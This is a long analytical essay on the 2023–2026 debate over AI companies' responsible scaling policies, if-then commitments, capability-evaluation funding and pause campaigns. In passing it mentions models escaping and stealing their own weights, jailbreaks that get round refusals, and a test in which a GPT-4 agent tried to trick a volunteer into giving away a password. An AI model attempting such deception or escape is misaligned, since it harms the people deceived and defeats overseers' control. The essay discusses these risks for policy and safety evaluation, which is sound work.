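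Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and had helped develop RSPs. He was promoting them, but in a post that October he wrote that they were no substitute for regulation. He argued that some developers would probably never adopt them, that oversight of the others would be inadequate, and that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to provide voluntarily. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

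He nevertheless expected RSPs to help by showing lawmakers what developers could already do, giving everyone practice with the procedures, and making it easier to argue that serious precautions were legitimate. He would have had significant reservations if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He said he was no expert on policy, but that people who knew more about it broadly agreed with him.

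Christiano's reply shows that he was not offering RSPs in place of laws. It is a weaker answer to Campos, who predicted how companies and politicians would use the policies, whatever their designers intended.

Karnofsky addressed that prediction in *We're Not Ready*. If rules that went well beyond what companies wanted had strong political support, he expected governments to treat any industry scheme as a minimum for regulation. Without that support, he thought strict laws were unlikely anyway, and industry standards that included conditional pauses would be a major benefit. He therefore thought the risk that RSPs would weaken regulation was fairly low and worth taking.

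The argument works if RSPs do not affect political support for regulation. But the critics worried that RSPs would reduce that support, because politicians who believed companies were handling the problem would feel less pressure to act. A government that might have gone beyond the minimum could then settle for it, or pass no law at all.

There was some evidence for both sides at Bletchley. The scaling roundtable concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to regulate, which is almost exactly what Karnofsky had predicted. According to the chair's summary, several participants also thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course".

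Sunak said in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that companies should not be "marking their own homework" but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". When reporters at the summit asked why the arrangements were voluntary, he answered that "legislation takes time, and we need to move faster", as Data Center Dynamics reported in *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*. He indicated that binding rules would probably be necessary later, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*.

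This is close to what Leahy had warned about, since Sunak could point to the voluntary arrangements when people asked about legislation. But it is weak evidence that RSPs caused the delay. Sunak said he was reluctant to regulate on principle, because he believed in innovation, and the agreement he was defending was mainly about government testing of new models. He might well have said the same if nobody had ever written an RSP. The requirements of later laws are a better test of Karnofsky's prediction, and several of those laws did draw on company policies.

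### Campos's case for ordinary risk management

Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, and had studied safety rules in other dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. In those industries, he wrote, an organisation has to show that the risk is below an acceptable level. An organisation that does not understand its technology well enough to show this has failed, even if nobody has found a specific danger. Engineers can make such a case for a nuclear power plant because they know how it works and how it can go wrong, but nobody could make one for GPT-5, then expected to be OpenAI's next model.

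He compared METR's outline of a good RSP with ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management.

| Step | What risk management requires | Campos's criticism of RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The organisation states in advance how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, and considers the views of those affected. | RSPs name dangerous capabilities but do not state how much risk is acceptable. |
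| Identification | It searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet. | RSPs start with a few known dangers and largely ignore how capabilities might interact. |
| Assessment | It estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk, using expert forecasts if there is little data. | RSPs rely on capability evaluations, which are better suited to monitoring risks that someone has already identified. |
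| Treatment | It adds safeguards until the remaining risk is below the stated tolerance. | RSPs list safeguards without showing how much risk would remain. |
| Reporting | It informs the people exposed to the risk. | Anthropic planned to publish results only after deployment, when people had already been exposed to much of the risk. |

Campos's best example of a missing number came from Anthropic's RSP, which called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world or get past simple security measures to steal its own weights. He asked whether "unlikely" meant one chance in 10, 100 or 1,000. If ten models each independently had that chance of escaping, the probability that at least one would escape would be about 65% at one in 10, 10% at one in 100, and 1% at one in 1,000. Campos doubted Anthropic could show that the figure was below one in 1,000. Without a number,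 he added, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

METR's example of a biological-weapons threshold had a similar problem. A model would cross it if it could help most people with any life sciences degree develop a weapon about as effectively as people with specialised PhDs could without AI. Campos asked why the line was at "most", and whether it would be acceptable for 10% of them to succeed. The answer depends on how many people would try and how many deaths society is prepared to risk, and the threshold included neither.

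Estimating the risk from each known danger would still leave out dangers nobody had thought of. Campos pointed to Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed such an accident was possible, and to Fukushima, where many things went wrong at once. He thought RSPs would miss similar surprises in AI because they did not require developers to look for them systematically.

Campos informally asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how poorly anyone could measure capabilities at the time. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. For comparison, US nuclear regulators required reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage, a far smaller disaster, below one in 10,000 a year. An informal survey like this is not good evidence of the actual risk, but it does show that people who took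 the danger seriously could read the ASL-3 safeguards as allowing a risk that no other industry would accept.

Campos called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitments worthless, since every company considers itself responsible. He doubted that requiring a company to explain itself to the authorities would restrain it if the government had been too inattentive to regulate. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version.

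He proposed that developers rename RSPs "voluntary safety commitments" and say prominently that they could not show the policies were sufficient and did not recommend them as law. Each policy should also link to a description of measures that would be sufficient. Companies could promise to adopt those stricter measures if every large competitor did too, enforcement was reliable, and governments let them cooperate despite antitrust law. This is also an if-then commitment, but it depends on what competitors do rather than what a model can do.

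To check whether existing policies were adequate, he suggested that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a range of views. The panel would estimate, for example, the annual chance that a particular state would steal an ASL-3 model, what would probably happen next, and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 gave any warning. The method would be public, though the panel might have to keep some answers about theft confidential.

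Christiano accepted much of this. He called Anthropic's evaluations "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted later ones to relate more clearly to risk, along with outside audits and independent oversight. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, and thought that very good RSPs, properly implemented, might reduce the overall risk tenfold. He agreed that people could reasonably object to the word "responsible" if private companies were still causing a 1% risk of extinction, and thought that a more pessimistic person might put the remaining risk of a global catastrophe above 10%.

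These are one person's estimates, and he did not show how he reached them. They support having RSPs instead of nothing, which Campos could accept without agreeing that the remaining risk was tolerable. Christiano largely conceded the point about the name.

It is unclear whether anyone could have produced the numbers that Campos wanted. Reactors have known ways of failing, whereas estimates for future AI models would depend heavily on judgement and might look more precise than they were. Campos answered that nuclear safety had the same problem in the 1970s, when serious accidents were too rare to give a reliable failure rate, and that the industry got better at estimating risk by doing it. The British government's paper partly matched his position. It advised developers to consider unlikely but severe harms, to define thresholds by outcomes as well as capabilities, and to make tests specific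 enough for different observers to agree on the result. But it left each company to decide how much risk to accept, the decision that Campos least wanted companies to make.

### The accusation of dishonesty

Leahy and Gabe made a more personal charge in their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety, business and politics who privately thought that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can do, should ideally stop. These people thought a stop was unachievable, so they argued for something milder and kept quiet about their real view for fear of losing credibility. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably led listeners to believe something false. Their latest example was people who endorsed RSPs much more loudly than they said that all AGI development should stop.

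Leahy and Gabe said it was doing practical harm. When they called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and METR had described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground". If Leahy and Gabe were right, a pause looked unrealistic partly because people who wanted one would not say so. That would weaken the coalition argument, which assumed that few people wanted to pause.

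In the most popular comment on the essay, a reader objected that withholding an opinion may be misleading but is not what most people mean by lying, and that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest either. Someone who would prefer a $20 hourly minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader suggested that many people at the laboratories and at Open Philanthropy had not called for a stop because they did not believe in one.

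A third reader only partly shared the authors' view but explained their suspicion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a US Senate committee pressed him on his worst fears in May 2023, he spoke only of "significant harm to the world". Amodei had mentioned a 10–25% chance of catastrophe on a podcast but not in his own Senate testimony. The reader also noted that Anthropic had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, which gave it a strong incentive to decide that its models had not yet reached ASL-3.

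Leahy and Gabe had called Christiano's silence the "loudest". Christiano published his views on the same forum at about the same time. He wrote that if the world were united in wanting to minimise catastrophic risk, a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, including limits on some computing hardware, would reduce the danger significantly more than RSPs. But he thought such a pause would have major downsides and was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, so he did not want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause that applied only in the West and did not limit hardware, for much the same reasons as Karnofsky.

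Christiano also thought the current risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good enough plan to detect and respond to increasing danger. He agreed with Leahy and Gabe about what an ideal world would do but disagreed about what was defensible in the actual one, so he was not simply hiding agreement with them. But he thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses, such as requiring new protective measures before anyone trained a larger model or limiting how fast developers could increase effective compute.

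Karnofsky's post came closer to what the essay had asked for. Leahy and Gabe wanted the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all progress towards AGI would stop, and that otherwise the chance that everyone would die was above 10%. A few days later, Karnofsky wrote that the risk of a world run by misaligned AI was above 10% and that he would pause immediately if he could, so he could no longer be accused of hiding that preference. He was writing for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, and a world run by misaligned AI need not mean that everyone dies.

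These statements answer the accusation of dishonesty for the two men who made them, but do less to address the effect that Leahy and Gabe described. Readers of both posts would know that two leading supporters of RSPs thought a global pause would be safer. A minister at Bletchley, however, was more likely to read about RSPs as "responsible capability scaling" in a government paper.

### The alternatives in *Taking control*

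Miotti and Wasil wrote for the governments attending the summit and raised five objections to RSPs. Two, similar to Campos's, are that the tests cannot cover every dangerous capability and that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, with nobody to enforce their promises. A third is that RSPs reverse the usual burden of proof by letting development continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous. This is broadly right about the first levels of Anthropic's policy, although the company had tried to set its tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, and its sketch of ASL-4 would have required positive evidence of safety.

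The remaining two objections are weaker. Miotti and Wasil complained that RSPs did not require companies to specify how they would respond to a dangerous model, or whether they would pause, but Anthropic's policy did specify this. They also pointed out that nobody knew how to make the most advanced systems safe, as Anthropic admitted. Under an RSP, however, missing safeguards are a reason to pause, so this objection works only if the company would break its promise. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to remove its pause commitment is better evidence for that suspicion than anything available in 2023.

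In place of RSPs, *Taking control* recommends an international institution called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most powerful systems. Governments would set two limits on the computing power used to train a model:

- Above the higher limit, only MAGIC could train models. The proposed starting point was 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations), which the paper describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT.
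- Between the two limits, a company would first have to convince a regulator that its model kept the risk of extinction acceptably low.
- Below the lower limit, which covers most AI development, nothing would change.

MAGIC would revise the limits as better algorithms allowed more capable models to be built with the same computing power. This addresses one of Karnofsky's worries about partial pauses, that a fixed limit on training runs would become less effective over time. National and international regulators would also be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use in an emergency, and would practise doing so. In one suggested drill, a government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

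The paper's examples of proof of safety include showing that a model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting round its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. But Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that experts did not yet know how to demonstrate safety in this way. Until someone worked out how, an honest regulator would have had to refuse every application between the two limits, so in practice the plan would have stopped companies from training any large model. *Taking control* would make developers wait even if their models were harmless, whereas under RSPs the public bears the risk that a test misses something.

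The proposed limit depended largely on whether governments would agree to it. The paper cited polls in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow down AI development and 74% of British voters wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. ControlAI commissioned the British poll. The results suggest that the public was more cautious than the companies, but people who favour slowing down in a poll have not necessarily accepted a limit set at the level of a product many of them already use.

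The timetable was even more ambitious. One major country would first impose a national limit, other countries would receive a draft treaty six months after the summit, and most major AI powers would sign within a year, by November 2024. No government had imposed such a limit by then. Supporters of RSPs can take this as evidence that they were right about what was politically possible, while Leahy and Gabe could answer that too few of the people who wanted a stop had asked for one. ControlAI still appeals directly to governments, and in its 2026 campaign in Britain it asks members of Parliament for a law prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI.

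## Open Philanthropy's grants for evaluations and standards

The 2023 dispute over RSPs was partly about capability evaluations, which hardly anyone had built yet. Campos distrusted them, and even Christiano thought Anthropic's were very rough. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky co-founded, offered to fund better ones. Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants for donors to make, and its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

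### Tests for the "if"

An if-then commitment needs a test that shows when its condition holds. Open Philanthropy gave this as one reason for its early 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations. It worried that existing evaluations were not mature enough to serve as such tests.

Better tests improve detection, and they may also help adoption if they win the trust of people who doubt the danger. They do much less to improve compliance. In the earlier invented scenario with poor tests and poor compliance, a conditional pause had a 3.6% chance of stopping development in time. Raising the tests' detection rate from 30% to 90% would triple that chance to 10.8%, but developers would still break four out of five promises.

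When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened its call for benchmarks in November 2023, it gave the broader reason that experts disagreed about the likely effects of AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions it chooses, such as running code or browsing the web, and returns the results to it. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected only a modest effect on a few sectors. Most existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement because they tested whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy hoped that harder tests would bring researchers closer to agreement, so that policymakers could match safety and security requirements to the actual risk.

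It wanted three properties above all:

- **Construct validity.** A high score should mean that the agent can do the real thing. The funder therefore preferred tasks from real professions and held benchmarks based on games to a higher standard.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest tasks should take a typical human expert at least a few hours, like the sample tests in Anthropic's first RSP. As an extreme example, the funder cited Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars.
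- **A continuous scale.** Scores should rise gradually as agents improve. On several benchmarks, models had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, which leaves little time for a warning.

Partial credit is one way to make a scale more continuous. In one earlier test, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving away a password. It researched the volunteer and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake web page was unconvincing. A pass-or-fail mark would not show how much of the task it could already do. Anthropic needed this kind of information for its testing schedule, because each warning was supposed to come well before a model became dangerous.

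The call excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or have good values. It therefore funded evidence about the "if" part of a commitment, leaving the safeguards that make up the "then" part to other programmes.

### What the money paid for

Most of the figures below come from Open Philanthropy's own pages. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the grants to Epoch, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* (2026) reproduces Open Philanthropy's entry for Palisade, which studies what AI systems can do and how people might misuse them.

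| Date | Recipient or programme | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and November 2022 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $265,000, then $1.25 million over two years | General support for alignment research |
| June 2022 to October 2026 | Epoch AI | $47.8 million in nine grants | $3.4 million for computing, a tracker of data centres and a mathematics benchmark; the rest is general support or has no listed purpose |
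| November 2023 to July 2024 | Call for benchmarks of AI agents | $25 million | Measuring how close agents are to doing consequential real-world tasks |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Call for studies of language models' effects | $2 million | Research on real-world effects, including an expert forecasting panel |
| June 2024 | Palisade Research | $1.68 million | General support |
| Early 2025 | Call for better capability evaluations | $200,000 to $5 million per grant; no total given | Harder tests, better science of testing, access for outside testers |
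| Closed January 2026 | Call on AI governance | Typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant; no total given | Six areas of governance, including company policies and technical standards |

The published reasons for the ARC grants do not mention evaluations. Open Philanthropy described the first as support for alignment strategies that industry could adopt immediately and scale to future systems. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* gives a similar reason for the second. The grants were general support, which ARC could spend as it chose, and the second covered the months in 2023 when ARC's evaluations team was devising RSPs, so some of the money may have paid for that work. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists no other grants to ARC.

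The evaluations team became METR, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy became one of its main funders. METR credits its first institutional-scale funding to The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. It also thanks more than a dozen other supporters by name. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them, but the list ends with "many others", so a grant is still possible.

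ARC's evaluations team was ineligible for funding from the benchmark call because of a conflict of interest, although its work was the model for the call. Ajeya Cotra, who led both 2023 calls for Open Philanthropy, was married to Christiano, then head of ARC. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff.

The British and American AI safety institutes soon used two of the tests that the call paid for, running them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench covers biology research skills, such as designing protocols, and Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges. But by early 2025 a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, and Cybench measured only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability.

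Open Philanthropy therefore asked for harder tasks in its 2025 call. In 2023 it had accepted tasks that would take an ordinary expert a few hours, but it now wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing one is only weak evidence that a model has it. The developer can then decide that the test was too cautious and continue, as Anthropic's first RSP allowed. That decision would be much harder to justify if the model had passed a sufficiently demanding test.

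A good RSP needs both independent testing and protection against theft, but outside testers often had little time with a model, and tighter security would make access harder still. The 2025 call therefore also invited research on ways for a developer to prove a result without handing over the model, for example by running an outsider's test inside protected hardware. The funder admitted that this would need significant breakthroughs.

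When Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced the 2025 call, a commenter dismissed company safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and evaluations as an input to ineffective governance. The staff member who had posted the announcement replied that companies were not the main audience for the results and that, in the long term, voluntary frameworks should not determine which models developers deploy or what safeguards they use. This answers the charge that the funder relied on companies' good intentions, but it also means that the value of the tests depends on governments' willingness to act on them.

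Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance came closest to funding RSPs specifically. It invited work on practices that frontier companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require, such as red lines for scaling, if-then commitments, incident reporting and third-party audits. It separately invited work on safety and security standards, government policy and international agreements. Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time finding gaps themselves, but it expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year.

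Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, over 50% more than the year before. Epoch received $22.7 million in October 2026, almost as much as the whole benchmark call had paid out. Epoch does not recommend policies or campaign for them, and much of its work concerns general trends in AI. Grants to Epoch are not grants for RSPs, though they may help people judge how soon a dangerous capability will arrive.

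### Would the tests speed up AI?

Developers can use a good benchmark to improve their models, and impressive results can attract investors. Cotra expected her calls for proposals to bring superhuman AI closer. But she thought this harm was smaller than the benefit of convincing people that such AI might be near, if that was true, and of "enabling a regime of precautions gated to capabilities".

Before going ahead, she checked whether informed colleagues would want to stop her. She was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take a risky step alone. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone, even if most of the others think the step is a mistake.

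Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, describes how she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, staff at AI companies and the main schools of thought. They received a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects, with a deadline of 8 September 2023. Thirty replied:

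| Overall view of the plan | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Support was less enthusiastic than these totals suggest, because 11 of the 30 respondents said their first instinct was to feel torn. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had opposed the plan, though, a majority (25 of 47, or 53%) would have been in favour. A more serious limitation is that Cotra chose the sample and many of its members had ties to the work. The respondents who agreed to be named included Christiano, Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and Hubinger and Kaplan of Anthropic.

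Nate Soares answered "no idea." He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous capability, and would have preferred to put hard limits on capabilities immediately. He thought evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way. His second objection applies to RSPs as much as to the grants, since a developer that detects a dangerous capability still has to know how to respond.

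Oliver Habryka leaned positive. A $5 million grant to train models on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought smaller fine-tuning runs costing under about $1 million were probably good on balance. Kokotajlo was positive but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Respondents had been told to ignore that possibility when answering the main question, so the survey did not compare the plan with other uses of the money.

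Cotra already favoured the plan when she sent the survey, and the replies gave her no reason to drop it. In the published call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the tests might speed up dangerous AI but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. It refused to fund work mainly intended to build better agents, but accepted that some projects might incidentally improve agents while producing baseline scores.

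*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* complains that Open Philanthropy's ban on funding agent development failed in practice. At least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering tasks, led by Karthik Narasimhan, who had described his goal as building intelligent agents. The benchmark itself fits the funder's rules. But the people best able to test agents often build them too, and the ban cannot stop them from using what they learn in their own agents.

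### Did Karnofsky steer the money?

A commenter on *We're Not Ready* told Karnofsky that he had "a huge amount of clout" over hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety. Karnofsky had opened the post by stating that the views were his own and not Open Philanthropy's. But he was its Director of AI Strategy, so it is reasonable to ask whether the grants followed his opinions.

The dates partly support the suspicion. Karnofsky was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy recommended the ARC grants in 2022, but RSPs did not exist yet, and Open Philanthropy gave alignment research as its reason. He went on leave in 2023 and stepped down as co-chief executive that July. Cotra drafted her plan in late July and early August, while he was helping METR with RSPs, and the calls opened within about two weeks of his October post.

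But Cotra had other sources for the idea. In her email, she described the project as similar to recent work by ARC's evaluations team, and her husband ran ARC. The benchmark call thanks more than two dozen people by name for drafting, comments or discussions, but not Karnofsky.

Holden Karnofsky's influence is easiest to see in the 2025 call for proposals, which Catherine Brewer largely drafted with Alex Lawsen. The call refers readers to Karnofsky's Carnegie paper for background on if-then commitments, and its list of priority capabilities draws on his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Karnofsky had by then left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic, so his influence came through his published arguments rather than authority over grants.

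Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, also described a collective effort. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited company RSPs and other concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. Karnofsky belonged to that group and, according to his METR profile, was an unpaid adviser to METR. The evidence fits colleagues sharing an idea better than it fits one man directing the money, though private conversations could have mattered more than the published record shows. When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie in 2024, he wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions.

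He thought somebody should campaign for a pause, but none of the grants in the table paid for such a campaign.

### Money for pause campaigns

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired the group's name. Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

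Elmore told potential donors in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that the funder had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew it had done so to serve Anthropic's interests. Elmore knows about the refusal first-hand, but she inferred the motive. Karnofsky's marriage makes her inference understandable but does not prove it.

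Muehlhauser explained the funder's choices differently, though he was answering misconceptions in general and did not discuss PauseAI. He wrote that no one can tell from a rejection why the funder made it, and that most guesses he had seen were wrong. Because the funder was so uncertain about the risks and how to reduce them, most of its AI money went to training people and producing basic knowledge, and less to advocacy for specific measures. He also thought frontier companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and said grantees regularly proposed policies that nearly all of those companies opposed.

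This explanation would account for a refusal to fund PauseAI even if the funder had no wish to protect Anthropic. But the funder was not neutral between policies. It said it would pay people to develop if-then commitments, and Muehlhauser valued quiet work over what he called "splashy public communications". A group that organises protests was unlikely to do well by that standard. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but this political restriction is different from the one Elmore alleged.

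A supporter of a pause wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing existential risk. His top five candidates for a donation included Palisade and PauseAI US. The grantmaker who had investigated Palisade replied that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to it. But the grant's stated purpose was to support a group that studies AI capabilities, so it does not show that Open Philanthropy would fund a pause campaign.

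Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (May 2026) records a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness. Open Philanthropy gave about five times as much to the Princeton benchmark alone. The difference matters to Karnofsky's argument that too few people would support an immediate pause, because a small, thinly funded campaign is weak evidence of how many people a larger one could persuade. Elmore complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea of a pause.

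## The 2024 Carnegie paper and its weapons-advice example

The Carnegie Endowment published Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* on 13 September 2024. Until then, Karnofsky had promoted if-then commitments mostly in private, for instance by encouraging companies to adopt them. He wrote the paper for people who did not know the idea, and built it around one detailed example, a commitment about AI models that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for better evaluations referred applicants to the paper.

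The example resembles parts of several company policies, but he did not copy it from any of them. He wanted to set it out without the commercial and legal concerns that shape a company's own document.

### The tripwire

Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and very few of those want to. Karnofsky thought that an expert might be able to guide a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If a model could replace that expert, anyone with access to it could get the same guidance. He acknowledged that experts disagree about how easily individuals could make biological weapons, and that tighter controls on materials might stop even a well-advised novice.

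The tripwire capability in his example has four parts, and the figures are his suggestions:

- **The person.** Someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep relevant expertise or experience.
- **The help.** The model advises this person interactively, as a human expert would.
- **The chance of success.** With that help, an attempt to produce and release the weapon would have a substantial chance of succeeding, for instance more than 10%.
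- **The harm.** The weapon could cause catastrophic damage. Karnofsky set no figure, but for comparison he cited estimates that COVID-19 caused 7–13 million excess deaths.

This tripwire is more precise than the threshold of "most" people that Campos criticised in 2023, and it sets the limit at the 10% that Campos had asked about. But the 10% applies to a single attempt. If seven people tried independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 52%. The risk to the public therefore also depends on how many people would try, which the tripwire leaves out.

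### The safeguards

A developer whose model has this capability could deploy it only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer could not do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

The rule on storage is stricter than METR's 2023 example, which required a developer with inadequate security to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more such models. Taken literally, Karnofsky's rule would require a developer to delete a finished model it could not protect. He expected that, in practice, the developer would have to pause earlier, when its models showed signs of approaching the tripwire.

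Neither requirement was easy to meet in 2024. Users could still "jailbreak" models, getting round their trained refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead, but they might not find all of it, and removing it could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. They would also have to do this before training, because repeating a training run is very expensive.

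Karnofsky suggested checking the deployment safeguards with a red team, a group that tries to extract dangerous help and approves the safeguards only if it fails. For storage, he pointed to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on the security needed against different kinds of attacker. The commitment mentions only terrorists, who are easier to keep out than a foreign intelligence service, though he hoped if-then commitments would eventually push companies towards that higher standard too.

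The same reasoning suggests that developers should not publish the weights of a model with this capability, since anyone could then remove its safeguards. Karnofsky was more hesitant about this because open models help outside researchers and speed up innovation. He thought some risks might justify expensive protection for a private model without justifying a ban on releasing an open one.

### The margin before the tripwire

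A developer that waits for clear proof of the capability will already have the dangerous model. A commitment can therefore take effect earlier, when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Karnofsky called the gap between that point and the tripwire a buffer. The three main company policies of the time each had some version of it.

| Developer | Capability closest to Karnofsky's tripwire | What follows | Margin |
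|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, meant to trigger with a sixfold increase to spare |
| OpenAI | Help that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | No deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium", and stronger security for the weights | Tests at every twofold increase |
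| Google DeepMind | Significant help for a non-expert in developing known biological threats | Safeguards chosen case by case; if they are not ready, a halt or further precautions such as more precise tests | A general promise of an "adequate safety buffer" |

A wide margin protects against tests that miss something and against later improvements to the model. It also means developers must pay for safeguards, or stop, while their models are still harmless. Karnofsky did not say how wide the margin should be for the weapons example, so a company that adopted his wording would have to decide how much of this burden to accept.

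### Four grades of test

Karnofsky described four kinds of test for this tripwire, running from the most informative to the most practical.

| Test | What happens | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised experiment | Capable novices try to make and release the weapon. Some have the model; a control group has only resources such as search engines and textbooks. | Failure would be the best evidence that the model lacks the capability, but nobody could safely or legally run the experiment. |
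| Laboratory approximation | Novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work. | Failure is strong evidence against the capability if the tasks are easier than the real thing and the novices have enough time and use the model well. |
| Human expert in the model's place | Novices consult a human expert by text chat; a control group has no expert. | Nothing about any particular model. If even an expert cannot help the novices succeed, the danger itself may be overstated. |
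| Question sets | The model answers questions on chemistry or biology, or helps a person answer them. | A poor score suggests that the model cannot replace an expert. A good score settles little. |

The experiment with a human expert would also show which steps novices find hardest. Testers could turn the transcripts into automated questions, such as asking a model to identify from a photo what has gone wrong in a participant's work.

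Most tests in 2024 were question sets, which were useful as long as models did badly on them. By 2026 models were doing well. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what to do when experiments go wrong. Three dozen leading experts, who each answered part of the test, averaged 22%. Novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own.

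Karnofsky had expected the easy tests to stop being reassuring. In December 2024 he proposed that each tripwire should also have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run within about a year. If a model passed, no remaining practical test could show it was safe, so the developer should act on the assumption that it might well have the capability. For the weapons example, the limit eval is a laboratory approximation.

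### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an experiment of this kind between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its type. Luca Righetti of METR, one of the study's two senior authors, had commented in depth on Karnofsky's paper.

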